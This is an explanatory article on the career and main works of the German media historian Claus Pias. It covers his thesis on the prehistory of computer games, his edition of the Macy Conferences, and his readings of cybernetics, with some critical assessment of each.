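# Claus Pias: career and main works of a German media historian

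## Who is Claus Pias, and how did he get from Weimar to Lüneburg?

Claus Pias (born 1967 in Cologne) is a German media historian who has been a professor at Leuphana University Lüneburg since 2010. His best-known book, which began as his doctoral thesis, is a history of the computer game that stops at the first commercial machines, where most such histories start. He also edited the modern edition of the Macy Conferences, ten meetings between 1946 and 1953 at which cybernetics took shape as a theory of control and communication in living beings, machines and societies. His later work treats computer simulation as a way of producing knowledge that lies between theory and experiment.

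Readers who think of media studies as research on newspapers, television and their audiences may wonder what connects these subjects. The academic field in which Pias made his career and his unusual idea of its purpose explain the connection.

### German media studies and its missing object

The field, called *Medienwissenschaft* in German, grew very fast in the 1990s and early 2000s. Pias recounts this growth with some unease in *Medienwissenschaft, Medientheorie oder Medienphilosophie*, an essay he wrote in Vienna in 2007. By then about 45 German universities taught the subject, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia alone offered more than 50 different media degrees, while university budgets were shrinking.

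This one name covered several older subjects. The study of the press split off from economics during the First World War, compromised itself under National Socialism and became an empirical social science in the 1960s. Film and television studies began at universities in the late 1960s. Pias half-jokingly calls its early form a "video recorder science", because lecturers needed a video recorder to show and quote films in a seminar room.

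Pias comes from a smaller and more combative group around the literary scholar Friedrich Kittler. In the 1980s Kittler attacked the way German literature departments interpreted texts. Drawing on Heidegger, Foucault and Lacan, he wanted scholars to look at the technologies that record, store and transmit language before asking what a text meant. Pias describes this as an ambitious minority programme that does not represent the whole field. Kittler's fame abroad makes it easy to mistake his approach for German media studies in general.

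Joseph Vogl, another literary scholar and later Pias's colleague in Weimar, contributed the idea of *Medien-Werden*, or "becoming a medium". In this view, devices, practices, institutions and forms of representation together take on the functions of a medium at a certain time and under certain conditions, so nothing is a medium by nature. Historians can study how this happened in each case.

The computer is Pias's main example. For the early cyberneticists it was an object of research, and by the 1960s it was a working technology. In the United States it became a "medium" around 1970, after pioneers of personal computing such as Ted Nelson and Alan Kay had read the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Germans were reading McLuhan too, but they did not connect him with computers. In Germany, the computer became a topic for media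 theory only in the mid-1980s, when people already had PCs on their desks. If being a medium were simply a property of the machine, it would be hard to explain why the computer became one at different times in the two countries.

Pias's definition of media studies follows from this. On the first page of *On the Epistemology of Computer Simulation*, Pias (2011) calls the field "not so much a discipline as a scholarly interrogation" of the part that symbols, instruments, institutions and practices play in forming, passing on, processing and storing knowledge. He therefore considers it "a kind of historical epistemology", meaning a study of how the conditions for knowing something have changed over time. Its scope includes aptitude tests, conference transcripts and weather models, all of which appear in his work.

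Pias accepts that media studies can study anything, which invites the objection that it has no object of its own. His list of things that media scholars have studied includes light, water, doors, railways, telescopes and the human voice, and he expects no agreed definition of a medium in the foreseeable future. He even thinks the field does good work because it has never settled on one. In his view, the standards of the older disciplines keep its work sound. Art historians and computer scientists who ask about media must still be competent in their own disciplines. He mentions a doctoral student who calls himself a media historian and believes that Germany around 1900 was "absolutist". Pias writes that historians will rightly refuse to take such a person seriously.

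This test is sensible for a single book but works less well for a field with its own chairs, degrees and examiners, where a candidate may never meet a historian or an engineer who could object. Pias sees this problem and, although he is a professor of the subject, concludes that it would be reasonable to leave the question of media until after the bachelor's degree, even if departments lost money as a result. He thinks students who ask whether they should learn philosophy, art history or computer science first have understood the situation correctly.

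He edited a book on the debate, *Was waren Medien?* ("What were media?"), a short collection of positions on the field. The title comes from a series of talks at the University of Vienna's Institute of Philosophy, where the media philosopher Lorenz Engell spoke in December 2006. The past tense fits Pias's view that things become media and may later stop being media. Catalogues and CVs date the book from 2010 to 2012; Pias himself gives 2010.

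### Weimar and the doctorate

In the Vienna essay, Pias remarks that media scholars could not have invented media studies. McLuhan and Kittler came from literature, and Elizabeth Eisenstein, who wrote on the effects of the printing press, was a historian. Pias also trained in other fields. According to the CV published by Leuphana University, he studied electrical engineering in Aachen, and philosophy, German studies and art history in Bonn and Bochum. A conference biography from about 2005, published by Media Art History, adds that his master's degree was in art history. His first book, published in 1996, was about the Austrian writer Marie von Ebner-Eschenbach and the visual arts.

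In 1993 Pias became a research assistant for the history of architecture at what is now the Bauhaus-Universität Weimar. Three years later he moved to an assistant's post at the chair for "History and Theory of Artificial Worlds", which Vogl later held. The chair's name influenced his thesis, *Computer Spiel Welten*. In the introduction, he writes that he will have to develop a concept of "artificial worlds" to explain how computer games model a world at all.

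Pias wrote his thesis quickly. In the acknowledgements he thanks Walter Bauer-Wabnegg for suggesting the subject in January 1999, and he received his doctorate from Weimar's Faculty of Media in 2000. The German National Library's record of the printed version, *Computer-Spiel-Welten* (2002), confirms the place and year of his doctorate.

It is less clear who supervised him. The common account names both Vogl and Kittler. The thesis contains no formal list of examiners, so the acknowledgements are the best evidence. Pias thanks Vogl for his ideas, his gift for putting things in order and many conversations during the writing. He thanks Kittler for spontaneously finding time for the topic despite countless other obligations. Vogl clearly guided the work. Kittler may well have been the second examiner, but the wording does not suggest that he followed the project from week to week.

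### Bochum, Essen and Vienna

In 2002 the Ruhr-Universität Bochum appointed Pias junior professor for "Media Technology and Media Philosophy". German academics had traditionally needed a *Habilitation*, a second and larger thesis, before they could hold a chair, and worked as a professor's assistants until then. A reform of federal law in 2002 created the junior professorship as another route. It is a fixed-term post of up to six years in which people with a recent doctorate teach and do research independently. It carries the lowest of three professorial pay grades, W1, and only some posts, such as one later advertised by the Universität Duisburg-Essen, come with a tenure track. Aviso (2009), the newsletter of Germany's communication scholars, still described it as a new career path with difficulties that needed attention.

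English-language biographies translate the title as "assistant professor" or, less accurately, "associate professor". They also give different dates. *Claus Pias*, a biography from the Berlin media art festival transmediale, places him in Bochum from 2001 to 2003. Leuphana's date of 2002 for the junior professorship is better because it matches the year of the reform, and because the festival's biography also dates the first Macy volume to 2002, a year too early.

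His next post is the least clear part of his career. Leuphana's CV lists no post between Bochum and Vienna, but around 2005 Media Art History introduced him as "full professor for Communications Theory and Electronic Media at University of Essen". Monoskop's *Claus Pias*, an entry in a wiki on art and media, also lists him as a professor there but gives the subject as "Communication and Media Studies". His publisher's author note to Pias, in *Computer Game Worlds*, also includes Essen among the places where he taught. However, a call for papers from February 2006, Warnke, in *HyperKult 15 (Lueneburg, 13-15 Jul 06)*, still lists him at Bochum.

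He almost certainly taught in Essen. Besides these biographies, the evidence includes his list of publications, which was still on a Universität Duisburg-Essen web server in 2017. The title of "full professor" comes mainly from one conference biography, and no source gives exact years. He may have stood in for a vacant chair, a common arrangement in Germany, while keeping his post in Bochum. This would explain both the call for papers and the gap in the Leuphana CV, but it is a guess, and an out-of-date affiliation would explain the call equally well.

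The name "University of Essen" is almost certainly wrong for the period. The university merged with neighbouring Duisburg's on 1 January 2003, and the order in which the biographies list his posts suggests that Pias went there after taking up his post in Bochum. If so, his employer was the Universität Duisburg-Essen. People still had reason to say "Essen". Roegge (2002), writing in *Uni Essen* for the university's press office, reported that in the dispute before the merger the Essen side demanded that all the humanities be concentrated on its own campus.

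The record is firm again from 2006, when the University of Vienna made Pias a full professor. He held its chair in "Epistemology and Philosophy of Digital Media" until he moved to Lüneburg in 2010. Leuphana University now describes his chair there as "History and Epistemology of Media", while other biographies, including *Claus Pias*, an author page from the Berlin publisher Duncker & Humblot, call it "Media Theory and Media History". The chair belongs to the Institute for Culture and Aesthetics of Digital Media, where he also built up several research centres.

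He also held several fellowships during these years. He was a member of the Junge Akademie, an academy for younger researchers in Berlin, and a fellow of the International Research Centre for Cultural Studies in Vienna. He was also at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study, in a stay that Leuphana University dates to 2009, and at the University of Konstanz in 2015. Berliner Festspiele's *Claus Pias* also lists an undated fellowship at a centre for the study of images at the Freie Universität Berlin. In 2017 he was a visiting professor at Princeton. In 2022 he went to Los Angeles for three months to work on the Cold War origins of talk about a "digital age", a project described in Villa Aurora & Thomas Mann House's *Claus Pias*.

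The same page dates his fellowship at the IKKM, a research institute for media philosophy in Weimar, to 2010. But Pias states that he began his project on the history of simulation there in 2008 and continued it at the Wissenschaftskolleg, so either he went to the IKKM twice or 2010 is a mistake. The earlier date matters more for his work because it shows that he was already researching simulation before he came to Lüneburg.

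### The editor

Many German students probably first encountered Pias as an editor. In 1999, while still an assistant in Weimar, he published *Kursbuch Medienkultur* with Vogl, Engell, Oliver Fahle and Britta Neitzel. The book is a reader of more than 500 pages, meant to help people find their way around media theory "from Brecht to Baudrillard" (a *Kursbuch* is a railway timetable). It reached a fifth edition by 2004 or 2005.

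The editors had to put together a textbook for a subject whose scholars cannot name its object, a difficulty Pias later described in Vienna. He complains that most introductions just set out the different schools side by side. The *Kursbuch* editors chose texts that do not take any medium, or any concept of a medium, for granted, so that readers could see the question of what a medium is come up in different forms. In a passage of their introduction that Pias quotes in his thesis, they admit that nobody quite knows which older discipline media studies descends from. Yet their subtitle refers to the "authoritative" theories, and whatever the editors intended, a reader that goes through five editions in about six years is likely to become a canon.

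In the Vienna essay, Pias also noted that media studies had almost no generally recognised journals. The *Zeitschrift für Medienwissenschaft* appeared two years later, in 2009, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' library record *Zeitschrift für Medienwissenschaft*. Monoskop calls Pias a co-editor but gives no dates. Being a co-editor does not imply that he ran the journal. It belongs to the members of the Gesellschaft für Medienwissenschaft, the field's learned society, and according to Zeitschrift für Medienwissenschaft, the editorial team comes from those members and changes over time. Leuphana University's *Prof. Dr. Claus Pias* also lists a reply he wrote in the journal to the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen in 2018.

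From 2004 to 2013, Pias oversaw the republication of Hermann Bahr's critical writings in separate volumes. Bahr (1863–1934) was an Austrian critic and playwright who wrote about modern art and literature as they were emerging. The volumes include *Die Überwindung des Naturalismus* ("The Overcoming of Naturalism") and a set of interviews on antisemitism. The edition is closer to Pias's work as an art historian, which included writing on Ebner-Eschenbach, than to his work on the history of computing. Monoskop mistakenly lists *Szenarien für den Kalten Krieg* ("Scenarios for the Cold War") among the Bahr volumes, but that book is about Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist.

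Pias and Vogl also edit *sequenzia*, a series on media studies and the history of science. Diaphanes, based in Zurich and Berlin, now publishes it, but the name first appeared in Munich in 2002, on the title page of Pias's printed thesis.

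## What did his doctoral thesis argue about the origins of computer games?

Monoskop lists a second German edition of the thesis, *Computer-Spiel-Welten*, from 2010 and an English translation by Valentine A. Pakis, *Computer Game Worlds*, from 2017. The publisher of the English edition summarizes its question as "Why do computer games exist?" Nobody had asked for them, so it is not obvious why they appeared when and where they did.

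### A history that stops at the first product

In his introduction, Pias sorts earlier writers on games into three groups. Chroniclers of progress list which game was the first to do something new. Educationalists ask what players learn. Critics compare games with films and novels, and mostly overlook the technology. Pias ends his own account at the point where all these writers start, and he calls everything after the first commercial games, with its higher speeds and resolutions, a beautiful "décadence".

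He looks instead at practices that supplied something the first games needed, including aptitude tests, time-and-motion studies, graph theory and weather forecasting. Most of them had nothing to do with play. Following Michel Foucault's work on how fields of knowledge form, he insists that these practices were not early forms of games and were not developing towards them. He therefore rejects the word "prehistory", but a few pages later he dates the "prehistory" of action games to the founding of experimental psychology. Readers have to decide in each chapter whether Pias has found a cause, a precondition or only a resemblance.

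The book has three parts, named after familiar types of game. Pias uses each name for a kind of problem that players share with users of "serious" software, rather than for a genre.

| Part | What the player must do | Where the same problem occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Action ("time-critical") | Choose the right action from a fixed set at the right moment | Graphical user interfaces |
| Adventure ("decision-critical") | Judge correctly at each fork in a path | Databases, routing in networks |
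| Strategy ("configuration-critical") | Patiently balance values that depend on one another | Weather models, object-oriented programming |

### Action: from a black box in Leipzig to PONG

The first part opens with *Tennis for Two*, which the physicist William Higinbotham built in 1958 for a visitors' day at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York. Higinbotham had worked on radar displays for bombers and on the ignition mechanism of the first atomic bomb, so he knew about ballistics and timing. He used the laboratory's small computer to show a ball's flight on a five-inch oscilloscope. Two players set the angle of their rackets with a knob and pressed a button to hit the ball.

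A player of this game reacts in time to something visible, using one of a few permitted actions, while a machine registers the result. Pias finds an early version of this in Leipzig in the winter of 1879–80. Max Friedrich, a doctoral student of the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, had people look into a black box while holding down a key. The experimenter closed a circuit, which lit a small card and started a clock. The person let go of the key as fast as possible, which put out the light and stopped the clock. Friedrich also found that practice helped, as when Wundt learned to take in numbers of five or six digits as quickly as numbers of one to three.

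American psychologists applied such measurements in the First World War, when the US Army tested about 1.7 million men. Many could not read, so a demonstrator at a blackboard acted out each task. In one test the men had two minutes to trace paths through mazes while orderlies walked around telling them to hurry. The psychologists wanted a time limit that let people do their best but left no time to rest. Pias points out that game designers look for a similar balance between a game that is too fast to play and one that is too slow to be fun. The army's psychologists recommended "high-score men" for work that required quick learning, and Pias wonders whether this was the first use of the term. For naval gunners, the psychologists built a device that, unlike Friedrich's black box, had a moving target, and it recorded how well a sailor followed the target and when he fired.

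Engineers were meanwhile measuring factory work. Frederick Taylor divided jobs into timed steps. Frank Gilbreth attached small flashing lamps to workers' bodies and photographed them with long exposures, so that each movement left a dotted line whose path showed its direction and whose spacing showed its speed. From these photographs he isolated basic movements such as searching, gripping and letting go. He reported that workers enjoyed seeing their own traces and tried to improve them, and he compared this way of working to a game. Pias thinks it was almost a computer game, except that workers couldn't see how they had moved until someone developed the film, and no program responded to them.

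Computers with screens filled both gaps. Pias follows them from the air-defence system SAGE and the early game *Spacewar!* to research on how to fit people and screens together, and compares two products from 1972. The Odyssey, a console Ralph Baer developed at a defence contractor, could show only dots and lines and could not keep score, so it came with some 300 accessories, including dice, cards and play money. It sold poorly. Nolan Bushnell's PONG offered only tennis, but it counted the points itself and made a noise when a player hit the ball.

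Pias quotes a description of two customers at the first machine, in a Californian bar. The instructions told them to avoid missing the ball. They watched it cross the screen until the score was 3–3, when one of them tried a knob. He soon hit the ball and heard the "pong". At 8–4 the other worked out his own knob, and they managed a short rally before the game ended at 11–5. No one had taught them how to play. For Pias, the sound rewarded a correct answer, and hearing it regularly showed that player and machine were in time with each other. Friedrich's subjects had also made something disappear by reacting to it, but the two customers paid a quarter to be tested.

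Pias links some stages of this history through people who knew each other's work. Wundt's former assistant researcher G. Stanley Hall took experimental psychology to the United States. According to Pias, Bushnell studied under Ivan Sutherland, who wrote an early program for drawing on a screen, and Bushnell saw the Odyssey's tennis game a few months before he built PONG. The link from Gilbreth to Bushnell is weaker, because Pias's account of PONG names nobody who had read Gilbreth or the army's reports. He shows that the two arrangements are alike, but not that one led to the other.

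### Adventure: a cave and a network

The second part starts with Will Crowther, a programmer at Bolt, Beranek & Newman, which built the first routing computers for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He and his wife Patricia explored caves in Kentucky. After they divorced, he recreated part of a cave as a text game, *Adventure*, and Don Woods at Stanford added treasures and a maximum score. Players type commands such as "go north" and usually need to draw a map. They complete the story by finding their way through the cave.

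Pias argues that Crowther faced the same routing problem in his work on the ARPANET and in his game. A packet of data on the ARPANET carried the addresses of its sender and recipient but no directions. The computers along the way determined the route, and users never saw it. In an adventure game, the player takes the place of the packet and has to make the routing decisions that the network made automatically.

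Pias then reads the program's code. Its opening lines limit the game world to 150 places, 100 objects and 35 verbs for actions. He also draws a small plot as a flowchart, the type of diagram that Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann developed in the 1940s to plan calculations. A variable for the key starts at 0, and players who reach the locked door with it at 0 can only turn back. Once they pick up the key, the variable becomes 1, the door opens, the variable returns to 0 and they move on. Players who miss the key in the description of the first room walk in a loop. Pias contrasts this with the German novel of education, in which conflicts gradually form the hero's character. The hero of an adventure game does not mature and needs only the right entry in the data to pass the next door.

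This works well as an analysis of how such games are built but is less secure as a history, and Pias says he is circling a set of connections more than deriving one thing from another. His footnotes contain a simpler explanation. Crowther said he had stopped caving and wanted to recreate it as a game for his children. A former colleague remembered that Crowther's group played *Dungeons & Dragons*, and that he wanted a computer version because it was hard to get eight people together for an evening. Pias mentions all this but still calls the technical problem decisive. Crowther's skill in routing may explain how he could write the game, but his reasons for writing it came from play.

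### Strategy: from war games to weather

The part on strategy is the longest. It begins with chess and the war games of Hellwig and Reisswitz, who between 1780 and the 1820s developed chess into a training exercise for Prussian officers. It continues with Lanchester's equations for losses in battle and operations research, the mathematical planning of military operations. The last chapters cover business games, the Cold War, Vietnam and object-oriented programming.

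Weather forecasting belongs in this list because it works much like a war game on a grid. Lewis Fry Richardson divided the map into cells, gave each cell values such as pressure and wind, and calculated the next state from the present one. Pias had already prepared this point with *Tennis for Two*. In the game's second year, visitors could change the force of gravity and play as if on the Moon or Jupiter. They could do this because a computer game contains a model with adjustable settings, whereas a real ball always obeys the same physics. In *Playing seriously*, Pias (2009) later called scientific simulations the "computer games of the sciences".

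This part of the thesis takes its idea of the player from game theory. In 1944 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined a strategy as a plan that fixes in advance what a player will do in every possible situation, given what the player would know at that point. Nobody can write out such a plan for chess, which by Claude Shannon's estimate has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. The definition therefore describes an ideal calculator, and critics of the thesis have focused on this point.

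### The player as a device

In the introduction, Pias calls the player a "device" and a second program. In an action game, the computer checks this device's output at set times. An adventure player retraces links that already exist in a database, and a strategy player optimises a set of values. He argues that players feel free because the plastic case and the protected code hide the program from them.

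This puts him at odds with the classic theories of play. Johan Huizinga and Roger Caillois described play as free and without purpose. The psychologist Jean Piaget held that play begins where children fit the world to themselves more than they adapt to it. Pias reverses Piaget's view, because someone playing PONG has to adapt all the time and loses the ball if they try to play it differently.

His essay "The Game Player's Duty", which Monoskop dates to 2011, is subtitled "The User as a Gestalt of Ports". A port is a socket through which a computer exchanges signals with another device. The idea behind the subtitle is already in the thesis, where Pias tries to find the player's "Gestalt", or shape, as a negative outline in the gaps that the hardware leaves. PONG has a gap for a hand that turns a knob in time, and the machine can register nothing else of the player. The thesis also explains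 the "duty" in the title, because Pias hyphenates the German word for "responsible", *ver-antwortungsvoll*, to bring out *Antwort*, "answer", so that a responsible player is one who answers on time.

### What game scholars made of it

The media theorist Wendy Chun says in her endorsement of the English edition that the book changed new media theory in Germany. Publishers print only favorable endorsements, so the work of other game scholars is better evidence of the book's influence. These scholars have mainly used its three definitions. In *Configuring = Deciding!*, Christopher Lukman (2025) names several researchers who found the definitions valuable for describing game genres. He prefers them to vague terms such as "interactivity" because they describe what a player does. Pias himself did not intend a theory of genres.

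Lukman also makes the most serious criticism. He writes that Pias, following Friedrich Kittler, whom he identifies as the second supervisor, adopted a "wholly cybernetic conception of the player", which treats people as processors of information. Lukman counters that good chess players first sense where a position is out of balance and only then calculate moves. He also argues that strategy games involve decisions just as adventure games do. In *Civilization V*, for example, players have to scout their rivals and choose between several routes to victory without knowing enough to calculate the best one.

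The overlap between types is a minor objection, because Pias was describing problems, and one game can contain several. The objection that he neglects experience is harder to answer. His best reply is the example of the Odyssey console. Its six plug-in cards each produced one pattern of movement, and players turned these patterns into eleven games by sticking coloured sheets on the television. The same moving dot could be a tennis ball or a hockey puck. What a game depicts can therefore change while the player's task stays the same, so a historian can study the task separately. Pias also explains why people keep playing, pointing to the rewarding sound, the well-judged time limit and the rhythm that makes players forget the time.

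This reply justifies his choice of topic, but he goes further and writes that human beings can no longer claim to be the subject of a media culture in which computers play with them. Circuits and code cannot prove this, because they record only what a machine accepts from people. Some of his own examples suggest the opposite. He describes how Bill Mitchell completed all 256 levels of *Pac-Man* after 19 years of practice. Mitchell and his friends learned the monsters' patterns by heart, then invented absurdly complicated moves that won them a few seconds of rest. Pias also quotes a caver's story about a woman who knew *Adventure* by heart and led a group out of the real cave without a mistake on her first visit. He takes this as proof that the game had programmed her. But on the way she had scrambled off alone to look at a spot called Witt's End because she had always wanted to see it.

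## What did he do with the records of the Macy Conferences, and how does he read cybernetics?

In 2000, the year he received his doctorate, Pias began work on a new edition of the Macy Conferences. The picture of the player that Lukman criticised in the thesis draws heavily on these conferences. Pias has since returned to them in several essays.

### Ten meetings in New York

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, which mainly supported medicine, paid for the conferences. Frank Fremont-Smith organised them for the foundation, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them. The participants met behind closed doors at the Beekman Hotel on Park Avenue. The conferences were first titled "Circular Causal, and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", and from 1949 "Cybernetics".

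They wanted a theory that could describe very different things in the same terms. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set value and turns the heating on or off, and a human body also corrects its temperature when it drifts. Their parts have nothing in common, but an engineer and a physiologist can draw the same feedback loop for both.

In *Cybernetics* (2004), Pias describes how the organisers built the first Macy Conference, in March 1946, around comparisons between fields. Von Neumann spoke about digital computers and Wiener about goal-seeking machines. The neurophysiologist Lorente de Nó supplied the biological analogy for von Neumann's talk, and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth did so for Wiener's. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson explained why the social sciences needed a theory, and F.S.C. Northrop drew comparisons with physics. At the end, the group applied game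 theory to problems in psychology and psychiatry.

McCulloch chose the participants just as carefully. His papers include a count of three each of mathematicians, physiologists, psychiatrists, sociologists and psychologists, and he accepted recommendations only if they kept the balance. He turned away people who wrote asking to attend.

### What the edition contains

According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, the first five conferences, held from 1946 to 1948, were by all accounts the liveliest, but their proceedings were never published. The physicist Heinz von Foerster edited the published "transactions" of the next five, held from 1949 to 1953, and from 1950 the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber helped him.

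The first volume of Pias's *Cybernetics*, published by Diaphanes in 2003, reprints all five published conference records in English. Their subjects vary widely. Claude Shannon presented a machine that could solve a maze, J.Z. Young described how octopuses learn, and Bateson discussed humour. The psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie spoke at four of these five meetings, on neurosis, hypnosis and the emotions. At the tenth and last conference, McCulloch summed up what the group had agreed on at the previous nine.

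The second volume, published in 2004, contains thirteen essays by scholars on topics from the history of government to cybernetics in East Germany, reprints of two founding papers from 1943, and more than a hundred pages of letters, agendas and other documents. For the early meetings, readers have McCulloch's account of the first three and about 25 pages of documents. They can learn who was supposed to speak and about what, but they cannot follow the discussion as they can from 1949 on.

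Pias writes that "sad circumstances" delayed the work by several years. He dedicated the second volume to four people who died before it was published, including von Foerster and the historian of science Lily Kay, who both have texts in it.

In 2016 Diaphanes published a single 736-page English volume, subtitled "The Complete Transactions". A new introduction by Pias, "The Age of Cybernetics", replaces an essay by von Foerster at the front, and the first discussion begins on page 29, as it did in 2003. The book omits the letters and agendas from the second German volume, so English readers know many of them only from Pias's introduction and footnotes.

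The subtitle of *Cybernetics* (2016) has caused some confusion. Leuphana's record describes the book as the complete transcripts of all ten conferences, but a Berlin library's catalogue entry correctly lists only five. The book is complete in that it contains everything the original editors published.

The publisher's bibliography also lists a 2025 softcover edition with the same number of pages. According to Diaphanes's page for the *Introductory Discussion*, that text is on pages 29 to 40, as before. This looks like a paperback reissue, not a revised edition.

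Fredrikzon (2021), reviewing *Cybernetics*, thinks the volume's greatest value is that readers can easily look up who said what at which meeting, and even who sat where.

### From shorthand to tape

The seating plans matter to Pias because he is interested in how a conversation became a book. McCulloch told a correspondent that the participants fought "in our shirt sleeves" and that each could delete his own more objectionable phrases before publication. The transactions are therefore edited texts, even though they read like a live debate.

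Stenographers took down the first conferences in shorthand. Von Foerster recalled that the editors had to arrange, smooth and condense these notes until they sounded like natural speech. They kept first names and some of the jokes to make the text livelier. In September 1949 one participant, John Stroud, urged the editors to use tape recorders and offered to bring his own.

Pias argues that this change made the cyberneticists notice themselves. In a draft preface from 1951, von Foerster wrote about tones of voice, gestures, smiles and which way a speaker turned his head. These small signals steered the discussion, much as a weak current can control a stronger one. Pias sees in this the beginnings of second-order cybernetics, a later approach that includes the observer in the system under study. Mead and Teuber rewrote the preface without keeping a single sentence, and Teuber asked von Foerster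 whether he still recognised his "child".

The deleted preface is a valuable find and supports the claim that at least one editor was thinking about the group in cybernetic terms. It is less clear that the tape recorder led to this thinking. A tape records tone of voice but not a smile or a turn of the head, so von Foerster must have noticed some of these things by being in the room.

### When was cybernetics, and who was it for?

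Pias's 2004 introduction, "Zeit der Kybernetik" ("The Time of Cybernetics"), opens with a book for young readers whose 1977 East Berlin edition urged them to study cybernetics. This was one of the last such appeals, because the first wave of enthusiasm had ended by the mid-1970s, after about 25 years. Pias lists several possible reasons why it ended, including political disfavour, too few permanent institutions and overconfidence, but does not choose between them.

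In the 1980s "cyber" came back in the words "cyborg", "cyberpunk" and "cyberspace". German spelling marks the break, with a K in *Kybernetik* and a C in the later words. By 2004 the "cyber" fashion looked dated to Pias, and the early period of cybernetics looked more impressive by comparison. Fifty years had also passed, about the time it takes for living memory to give way to archives, and he concluded that it was time to put the archives in order.

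Pias himself says that these dates fit the German-speaking countries best. He mentions that a speaker from the United States surprised a Berlin audience in 1965 by reporting that nobody in the US wanted to be called a cyberneticist any more, because too many people had joined the trend. Hagner and Hörl (2008) also place the boom between about 1950 and 1975 in *Die Transformation des Humanen*. Pias contributed an essay on art, science and computers to this collection.

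Before Pias, the standard history of the conferences was Steve Heims's 1991 book, subtitled "Constructing a Social Science for Postwar America". Pias praises the book but thinks its subtitle is only partly right. Some people did hope that cybernetics would help governments steer societies, but most publications from those years dealt with medicine or computers, and reviewers of the transactions wrote mainly for medical journals. Many were baffled. They called the volumes "stimulating", complained of loose reasoning and listed the talks because they could not summarise them.

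This evidence shows who read the transactions, but that does not quite answer Heims's question. Pias admits that medical journals were always likely to review them because a medical foundation had paid for them. Sociologists, psychologists and psychiatrists take nine of the fifteen places in the count from McCulloch's papers. According to Fredrikzon, Heims's main complaint was that cybernetics oversimplified fields for which it lacked the tools, and Pias does not answer that in detail. He focuses on other questions, above all what the participants meant by "digital".

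McCulloch wanted famous participants, and Pias found some of their refusals in the archive. Bertrand Russell replied that the conference sounded "exceedingly interesting" but that he was too tired for a pleasure trip to America. Albert Einstein politely called cybernetics a new branch of applied mathematics that might become an important tool for specialists, and said his own knowledge of it was superficial. Alan Turing's excuses were that he was lazy about travelling, that term was starting, and that he probably would not get permission. Pias suspects that official secrecy lay behind the last excuse.

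He thinks these letters help explain the founding of cybernetics, but all three date from 1953, the year of the final meeting. They show how well-known outsiders saw the project after seven years and contain little about how it began.

### Sharing models without understanding each other

In another passage that his co-editors cut, von Foerster wrote that the participants, who came from many disciplines, often did not understand each other. After six years the group still had no jargon of its own. He described the conferences as "an experiment with a set of conceptual models" that seemed useful in every field and that, once shared, also served as a means of communication.

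Pias bases his account of interdisciplinary work on this passage. In his account, a psychiatrist and an engineer could both use the feedback loop without agreeing on what a neurosis is or how an amplifier works. Hagner and Hörl make the stronger claim that cybernetics gave scholars a common language. Pias's version fits the published reviews better, because outsiders who had only the text could not find a common language in it.

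He names the models in *The Age of Cybernetics*, the introduction Pias wrote for the English edition. There are three:

- **Logic in the nervous system.** In 1943 McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts treated a neuron as something that either fires or does not, so that it can stand for a statement that is true or false. If a third neuron fires only when two others do, it represents "and". If one of them is enough, it represents "or". The same symbols can describe nerve cells, vacuum tubes or ink on paper.
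- **Information.** Shannon measured information by how improbable a message is, and left aside both its meaning and the material that carries it.
- **Feedback.** Also in 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour as the constant correction of errors on the way to a goal. A machine can do this as well as an animal.

Pias concludes from the first model that if a network of switches can represent any thought that someone can state clearly, the mind becomes a matter for engineers. Kant had asked what makes knowledge possible for human beings, and McCulloch answered with a circuit, which need not be human. Pias therefore thinks cybernetics anticipated Foucault, who predicted in 1966 that "man" would vanish like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. Hagner and Hörl also connect Foucault's phrase with cybernetics, but add a historical cause. They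 argue that biological ideas about breeding better human beings were discredited after the Holocaust, and that a technical picture of the human being could easily fill the gap.

According to Fredrikzon, the most important claim in the introduction is that all three models depend on the digital. Anything digital has separate states with nothing between them. Real switches and neurons pass through intermediate states, so treating them as digital means deciding to ignore those states. Fredrikzon calls this a "strategic forgetting" of the in-between, and points to Pias's discussion of it in his 2005 article "Analog, digital, and the cybernetic illusion".

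The participants argued about this from the first conference to the last. Von Neumann proposed treating living organisms "as if they were purely digital automata". The neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard gave a talk in 1950 on the problems of applying digital notions to the nervous system. McCulloch once cut off a discussion with "no, not now". Pias takes such moments as signs that the whole theory was at stake.

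His claim is convincing for the logical model, which needs neurons that are either on or off, but much weaker for feedback. The governor on a steam engine corrects the engine's speed with spinning weights that move smoothly and have no separate states. Pias has good evidence that the leading figures wanted a digital theory and defended it against objections, but not that feedback would have failed without one.

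### A cat that jumps into the future

The later introduction also deals with time. A cat chasing a mouse jumps to where the mouse is going to be. A gunner firing at an aeroplane must also aim ahead, and during the war Wiener worked on predicting how a pilot would try to escape. Pias argues that cyberneticists then applied this idea to whole societies. A government with enough data and the right feedback could set a goal and expect to reach it. He suggests that the proper tense of cybernetics is the future perfect, in which everything "will have been".

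As a result, a cybernetic government would rely less on laws and institutions than on constant measurement and small adjustments to people's surroundings. Pias, following the media philosopher Vilém Flusser, fears that this would erase the difference between what is and what ought to be, and with it the open future that political argument needs. In a footnote he writes that such fantasies from the 1960s are returning in talk of "big data". He therefore wants historians to read the cybernetics of the 1950s and 1960s also as a history of the present.

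Extending predictions from cats and mice to countries is difficult because voters and investors, unlike mice, read forecasts about themselves and may change their behaviour in response. Pias is describing other people's hopes, and he is clearly sceptical of them. Yet his warning about a closed future applies only if the predictions work, and the introduction covers the ambition more than its results.

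*Claus Pias on First-Order Cybernetics*, an English summary, quotes his gloomy conclusion that the established methods of understanding "have clearly reached their limits", because the technologies they are supposed to describe have already shaped them. If that is true, it must also apply to media history. Fredrikzon also hears Pias's regret in the introduction that a science concerned with basic questions about knowledge shrank into a computer science aimed only at better machines and programs.

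### Obedient machines and surprising ones

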